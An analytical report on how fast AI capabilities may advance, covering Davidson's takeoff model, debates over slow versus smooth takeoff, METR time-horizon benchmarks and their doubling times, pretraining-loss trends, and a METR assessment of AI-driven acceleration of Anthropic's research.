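Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced these analogies with an economic model that estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. AI could "readily" automate tasks if doing so would be profitable, organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it, and there were enough chips to run the AI in place of the people. AI at the 20% threshold would be worth about $10 trillion a year if businesses used it wherever it was profitable.

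Like the calculation for transition time (T), this one divides a distance in effective compute by a speed. Davidson's best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The speed depends on how much developers spend on training, how much computing each dollar buys and how efficient the software is.

Davidson first estimated how long the change would take if AI did not help with research. Effective compute would grow by 0.7 powers of ten a year at first, then by 0.4 once developers could no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run. At an average of 0.5 a year, growth of four powers of ten would take eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks gave 12 years. When Davidson assumed that AI would speed up research on chips and software, the estimate fell to about five years.

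Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs, to reflect uncertainty about them. The median fell to about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

| Share of simulations | Time from 20% to 100% is at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years |

The model contains no sudden jump in capability. Even so, if an institution began a 24-month response on the day AI reached 20%, it would finish too late in between a fifth and a half of the simulations. A late start would use up more than a proportional share of the time, because AI speeds up research as it improves, so each power of ten passes faster than the last. Davidson also expected superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically all cognitive tasks) less than a year after full automation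 became possible.

These numbers involve a lot of guesswork. Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary and says the evidence on the distance is weak. After adjusting by eye for what the model leaves out, such as delays in training and deployment, Davidson kept a median of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance that the change takes less than about four months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years. The model also cannot predict when AI will acquire a specific dangerous skill, such as superhuman persuasion, so an institution worried about that skill can't assume it has three years from the 20% mark.

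Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, so nobody can check the main forecast yet, but the assumed speed is easier to compare with events. Effective compute at the frontier now seems to grow by one to two powers of ten a year, against 0.7 at the start of Davidson's simpler calculation. At the current rate, four powers of ten would take two to four years even if AI sped up research no further. That rate may not last, however. Davidson's figure applies to a later stage, when developers may have less room to increase their spending.

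### Smooth does not mean slow

Davidson's three-year figure shows why the term "slow takeoff" causes confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for one lasting months or years, and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. By that standard, a takeoff that doubles the economy in four years and then again in one is moderate rather than slow.

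In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon objects that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth", and that policymakers new to the subject will think they have more time. A smooth takeoff could even end sooner than a sharp one, because developers can use early AI to speed up later research, while in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to research until near the end. Raemon proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and a commenter suggests describing separately how rapid a takeoff is and how soon it starts.

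A sharp takeoff in 2050 would give governments decades to prepare but few examples of what to prepare for. A smooth three-year takeoff starting in 2027 would provide plenty of examples, but governments would have very little time to use them. Some people at AI companies have argued that the second is safer.

### Starting early in order to go slowly

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon and have a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for this in detail. Its two authors, who did not work at OpenAI, did not fully accept the argument. They also granted that a smooth takeoff after a long wait would be better still if it could be guaranteed.

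The case for starting early is that waiting may make a smooth takeoff less likely. When the post was written, only a handful of companies were at the frontier. All were Western and most acknowledged the risks, so they might agree to slow down when danger appeared. Later there could be more developers, including less cautious ones. Waiting could also build up an overhang, meaning chips or methods that developers have but don't yet fully use. If governments banned large training runs for several years while factories kept making chips, the first run after the ban could be far larger than the last one before it.

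The argument also depends on time during takeoff being more useful than time beforehand. During takeoff, researchers can run safety experiments on powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Legislators, who tend to respond to events, have events to respond to, and the public can get used to AI and learn to counter its bad effects. On this view, it can be worth giving up some months now to gain fewer but more useful months later.

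A rough estimate in a comment on the post assumes that better algorithms matter about as much as better chips, so a six-month pause now would take away about three months at a more advanced stage. Leaving aside competition between developers, the pause would then be a net loss only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another comment values time during takeoff at ten times as much for alignment research, which means the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of 30. Nobody has measured either number, and the case for starting early depends heavily on both.

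The most direct objection is that companies can't choose a slow takeoff. They have some control over when they build powerful systems, but how fast those systems then improve depends mostly on the technology. A commenter who nevertheless favours acceleration imagines two equally likely worlds. In the first, alignment is very hard, and acceleration cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the second, overhangs matter, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. The average chance is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it, but that advantage comes from the increase assumed in the second world.

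*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a less favourable result for starting early, despite its title. If investment in AI would have reached its ceiling before takeoff anyway, raising it sooner does not change takeoff's maximum speed. If takeoff comes before that ceiling, as it would with short timelines, more investment makes takeoff significantly faster. The largest overhang in this model is in software efficiency, which AI systems use up quickly once enough of them are doing research.

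Davidson's model also links early AGI with fast takeoff. If AGI is easy to build, the distance from 20% to 100% is shorter, and developers still have plenty of chips to move into larger training runs. The combination Altman preferred, early AGI with a slow takeoff, is therefore relatively unlikely. But this link comes from how hard AGI is to build, which developers can't choose. The point about chips also gives some support to the early-start argument, because developers who have already committed most of their chips have less room for a sudden increase later.

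Later events give some support to the worry about overhangs. If gw is right that OpenAI applied two years of pretraining research at once, the sudden fall in its models' loss in 2026 came from an overhang. But companies have not consistently followed the strategy that the argument recommends, which depends on releasing systems in small steps so that the public and regulators can adapt. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic had an internal model that scored well above its best public one.

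### How quickly organisations change

Another view is that the speed of AI research matters less than the speed at which people put AI to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The essay predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes society, and each stage limits how fast that can happen.

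*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, lists the stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way of training models. Companies turn it into products, and individuals and firms decide whether to use them. Organisations then change their procedures and governments change their laws to suit the tools. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. In slides on the essay, Narayanan points out that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. Measures of use, which rise more slowly than benchmark scores, are a better guide to effects on jobs or hospitals.

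This view does not require AI research to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who adopted it because they were disappointed with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They give the example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

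Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of these delays. They ask how regulators could make drug testing faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. But if reforms like these succeed, AI will affect society sooner and institutions will have less time to respond. The argument for calm is strongest where the delays remain, or where safeguards improve as the delays shrink.

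Yudkowsky also expected regulation to hold up self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from slow adoption that AI's effects will be gradual, but Yudkowsky inferred that the public would see few effects before the dangerous ones. Which of them is right depends on whether AI has to spread through society before it can do serious harm.

AI may not have to advance gradually through real-world use if it can improve itself inside a company. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasting group AI Futures Project predicts that AI will begin repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years and that the resulting systems will overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to different views of how AI research works. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative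 isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect researchers to depend on what they learn from people using AI in the real world.

The evidence so far is divided. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers produced by AI agents, and they see a growing gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. Both findings count against an imminent loop of self-improvement. But Anthropic's use of Claude for most of its code shows that adoption can be fast when a company uses the technology it builds, and a self-improvement loop might need only one such company to change how it works. The 2025 essay's forecast covers decades, so evidence from the first year and a half can't confirm or refute it.

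### Harms that do not wait for adoption

Some harms require neither AI self-improvement nor wide adoption, so slow adoption does not delay them. A criminal with a capable hacking tool can attack a hospital that has never used AI. Developers can cause harm before they have any customers, as OpenAI did during a test in July 2026.

Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, offer a general reason to expect such harms early. They argue that destroying things is easier than building them, so people find the destructive uses of a new technology before the constructive ones, and society goes through a dangerous period until laws and customs catch up. This is plausible for weapons, but some of their main examples fit it poorly. Social media and junk food did harm because enormous numbers of people took them up, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a technology to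 cause harm.

So the relevant curve depends on the harm. Adoption is a reasonable guide to when AI will displace large numbers of office workers. The timing of cyberattacks depends more on when a sufficiently capable model reaches someone willing to misuse it. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They propose resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

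Resilience also takes time to build, and slow adoption can make it take longer. To protect itself against AI-assisted attacks, a hospital may have to replace old software, train staff and buy new defensive tools, perhaps including AI. The budgets and procedures that delay its use of AI for diagnosis can also delay these changes, while an attacker may only need to download a model.

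## What public benchmarks show about the speed of progress

A hospital has less time to replace its old software if the models available to attackers improve quickly. The main public evidence of how fast models improve comes from benchmarks run on successive generations of models. Most benchmarks cover only a short stretch of progress, because a fixed set of questions stops being informative once models answer nearly all of them correctly. METR's time horizon covers a longer stretch because it rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete, so testers can extend the scale by adding longer tasks.

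### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicted whether an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, would succeed at it. METR explained that agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but struggled to string many of them together.

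To measure task length, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Each agent makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results:

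p = 1/(1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. METR then plots the logarithm of h against the release dates of record-setting models. If the points lie on a straight line, the horizon is doubling at regular intervals.

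A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even for each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

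Transition time (T), the time it takes for success on a task to rise from 10% to 90%, depends partly on how fast an agent's horizon doubles. The horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks. Each fivefold increase in the horizon then multiplies the odds of success on a given task by four. Getting from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which takes a 160-fold increase in the horizon, or a little over seven doublings. T is therefore more than four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 26 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

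Those numbers apply to a mixed set of tasks. GPT-5's results suggest that AI can go from failing at a single task to doing it reliably in much less time. A regulator may therefore have a couple of years to respond to AI hacking in general, but only a few months to respond to a specific kind of attack.

### From seven months to less than four

The March 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published a revision with more tasks in January 2026. It added longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

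| Estimate | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, models since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6× |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6× |
| January 2026 tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9× |
| January 2026 tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | – | 17× |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | – | 10× |

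The drop from 165 to 131 days came mostly from METR re-measuring existing models on a larger set of tasks, not from newer, better models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different things.

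November's figure falls between January's estimates for models released since 2023 and since 2024. It confirms that progress has been much faster than the seven-month trend, but it is not evidence that the doubling time has shortened again.

The horizons themselves show how much ground models have covered. All but the last row use the January tasks and method.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
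|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – |

Faisal takes the last figure from a report in The Information. If a working week is 40 hours, the longest time horizon grew about 40-fold in the 21 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. An institution that began a 24-month response to agents that could do one-hour tasks in February 2025 would still have three months left at the end of that period.

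### How much the trend depends on the tasks

The intervals in the table are wide, but errors in the horizons do not necessarily affect the doubling time. If METR's human times were all twice their true values, every horizon would also be twice its true value, but the slope of the line would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and an error the size of the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

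A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so an estimate of when agents reached eight-hour tasks could be wrong by about four months at the November pace, or by more than eight months at the original one. An error that large could leave a company that can act in weeks with no warning.

The longest tasks are the larger problem, because the newest models' horizons depend on them. In January METR had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. If the estimates are too high, recent models look better than they are and the trend is too steep. ErnestScribbler raises a possible error in the other direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the trend is too shallow. The public data isn't enough to check whether this happened.

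Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. GPT-4's successors moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the fast growth in those years. It can't explain the growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already past 30 minutes.

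Critics have also questioned whether the growth is exponential. An exponential curve fits the original data very closely (R² = 0.98), but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a different interpretation. METR replies that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so the data so far can't show where a ceiling might be. The November result makes an early ceiling less likely, since the horizon kept growing for another year.

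METR has had trouble keeping its tasks long enough to measure the newest models. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It did not add longer tasks until November. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would have more than tripled in those six months, while the best-known public measure was least able to track it.

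### A forecast that lasted five weeks

On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of what it would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Cotra gave a 60% chance that the figure would be between about 15 and 40 hours.

About five weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, one doubling short of the median forecast with ten months still to go. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) conceded that her forecast had been too low. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass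 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

The figure reported in November, a working week, is at the top of Cotra's original range and well below the revised guess. The January median was too low mainly because it assumed too long a doubling time. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, doubling every 196 days gives about 20 hours by the end of 2026, while doubling every 131 days gives about 40. METR published the 131-day estimate later that January. An expert who had allowed for faster progress was still relying on a trend that was about to change. A regulator planning two years ahead would have the same problem, and the error would have twice as long to grow.

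Cotra also doubts that time horizons will mean much beyond a few weeks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month-long project quite well, and they almost have to divide one that takes years. If most large software projects can be divided this way, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project also rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that isn't captured in any document.

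If organising AI agents into teams works even partly, counting doublings would overstate how long institutions have to respond. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year requires between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at the current pace. A team of well-organised agents might cover much of that distance without any change in the underlying model.

### One acceleration or many

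METR's shrinking doubling time suggests that progress sped up, but a trend line can't show whether it sped up once or is still accelerating. A slow institution can plan for a faster pace if that pace holds steady, but if progress keeps accelerating, any plan based on today's pace will be out of date before it takes effect.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up on four measures. These were METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of several mathematics tests, and a measure based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

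Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another used separate lines for "reasoning" models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, and for other models. A third was a line that could bend at one date. The other five grew steadily steeper, and one of them, a hyperbola, reached infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure meant exponential growth, and acceleration meant that the doubling time was getting shorter.

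A flexible curve can fit every past result closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to data up to a cut-off date, measured its error on results from the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures, and two separate trend lines predicted scores best overall. Scores jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and those models then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. This finding held under four ways of choosing which models to include. But several steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the study could not establish the exact rate or rule out continuing acceleration.

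WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained them for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

The results since April fit a single step better than continuous acceleration. If the doubling time had kept shrinking, November's estimate should have been well below January's estimate of 89 days for models released since 2024, but it was about 110 days. The comparison is rough because the two estimates used different tasks.

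An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models account for the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch index. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. METR also noted the later change in Anthropic's internal index. This looks to nostalgebraist like one improvement in training methods that reached two companies at different times. If so, the pace at the frontier has not doubled twice. But a regulator that watches only the industry's best score could miss a doubling in one company's rate of progress if another company is still ahead.

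### The pretraining-loss record

The sharpest change in any public measure was in pretraining loss, where one might least expect it. Loss has no pass mark and no set of tasks that models can finish. It is averaged over a long text, so a lucky answer or all-or-nothing scoring can't make it jump. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, also predict that progress gets harder as loss falls.

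In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same text from its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before February and about 17% a year after.

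Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, as thezvi points out. Over much of the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5. OpenAI was getting nearly all of its gains from later stages of training, which loss does not measure.

In 2026 the pattern reversed. Loss fell steeply, while Techkoll reports that the Epoch index and METR's capability index stayed on trend. A regulator would have had to track both loss and the indexes to notice this change in pretraining as well as the earlier arrival of reasoning models, which loss did not reflect.

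Public evidence gives some support to gw's view that OpenAI was catching up after two stalled years. GPT-5.5, from 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, so part of the fall in loss after February only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. gw adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Catching up explains the start of the fall, but less easily explains why it continued to GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model beyond it, although gw suggests that OpenAI also had spare computing power to use up.

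The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is fairly short. It also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss. But that change came in 2024, so it could distort the slope before the break without causing the 2026 drop.

Loss is useful to institutions because developers can measure it early. Kaplan notes that it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so the forecast is available before the later stages of training and long before release. A regulator with access to loss measurements could gain months of warning time (W). The public gained none in this case, because OpenAI published the record nine months after the break.

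### Two tests that models climbed within about a year

Threshold dates avoid the arguments about curves and scales, and two recent benchmarks provide them.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles, similar to video games, whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

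The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

| Benchmark | First score | Later score | Time between | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
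| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup (GPT-6.2 Astra) | under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 | 8 months | about 6 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 12–13 months | 16–17 months |

The last column assumes that the odds of success grow at a constant rate, as they do on the S-shaped curve used earlier. Scores on neither benchmark have yet risen from 10% to 90% on the standard setup, so both figures are rough. Both are still far shorter than the four years that METR's original trend would imply for a broad mix of tasks.

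Progress on the Remote Labor Index also came in large steps. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in Anthropic's comparison, and Fable 5.2 nearly doubled that score. With Fable's release, the share of projects that agents failed fell from about four in five to less than three in five.

These cases probably overstate how fast AI improves in general. METR (2026) observed in January that benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. A test isn't worth building if models already pass it, and it attracts little attention if every model scores zero for a decade. The benchmarks people talk about are therefore the ones on which scores are about to rise. Institutions can still use the tasks designers are choosing now as a rough guide to what models will do next.

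### Work that a program cannot score

Benchmark designers also prefer tasks with answers that a program can check, and so do AI developers, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can verify success instantly. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Progress may have sped up much less on tasks with answers that a program can't check.

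Time horizons vary widely by type of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

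METR's software tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular code base. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

The November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that none of the designs was useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the best recent ones as borderline acceptable at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier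 were clearly below that standard. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with figures from AI companies' internal work. Naam converted recent models' scores on the Epoch index into METR time horizons to estimate the length of task the models should complete 80% of the time. These estimates were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a lag of about 18 months. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would suggest. The comparison uses converted scores, not METR's direct measurements, so the rough size of the ratios is more reliable than their exact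 values.

A lag of 18 months would be a real help to institutions if it applied to the capabilities they worry about. It may apply to much office work, although scores on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, still rose quickly. It is less likely to apply to hacking, because developers can automatically check whether an attack got into a computer and train on the result, and METR's test already includes cybersecurity tasks. The faster benchmark trends are therefore probably the safer guide for hacking. Skills such as manipulating people are harder to score, and a model could improve at them for some time before any public benchmark showed the improvement.

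## What studies inside AI companies show about acceleration

Public benchmarks don't cover models that companies have not released, and they don't show why a company's models are improving faster than before. Researchers need the company's own records to study either one. In August 2026 Anthropic shared some of its records with METR, which wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

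### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October assessing how fast Anthropic is improving its models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). It saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

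The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the choice of method adds more. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference may arise because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

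Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise them. The central estimate was higher than some specialists had expected. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

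The extra progress could also have come in a single jump. Mowshowitz writes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old slope also fits well. The difference matters to institutions because a jump reduces warning time (W) once, while a steeper slope also shortens every later warning.

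### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI supplies 80% of a 90% increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculate that it puts Anthropic five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

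Researchers gave different explanations for the speed-up in interviews. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now try far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

nostalgebraist's explanation, that one improvement in training reached OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later, needs no help from AI at all. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. METR's view allows for this in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. OpenAI's improvement stayed roughly constant at its new rate after the break. The fact that Anthropic's has also stayed fast is therefore weak evidence that AI has become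 the main cause, and METR must have had other reasons for thinking so.

Readers can't examine those reasons because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that this information could help other developers go faster.

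Despite the redactions, outsiders can partly check one of the two main findings, that Anthropic has sped up, because nostalgebraist finds the same break in the ordinary Epoch index, which uses only public models. They have to take the other finding, the 80% figure, on trust. They also have to trust METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

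METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It also disclosed facts that could count against it, including that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. The argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

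The first step assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better software must supply all the extra progress. If compute grows fivefold a year (0.7 powers of ten) and software efficiency grows sixfold (0.78), total progress is 1.48 powers of ten a year. Doubling that to 2.96 requires 2.26 from efficiency, which is 2.9 times as much as before. Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

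In the second step, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments matter equally. In a simple economic model called Cobb–Douglas, the rate of discovery is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If only labour increases, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step assumes that good ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the speed-up in labour may need to be about tenfold, as if each researcher could do ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because people in large teams slow each other down.

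The equal weights in the second step make a large difference. With equal weights, a speedup in software progress by a factor of 2.5 requires about six times as much labour. If labour had 70% of the weight, the same speedup would require less than four times as much, and if it had 30%, about 21 times as much.

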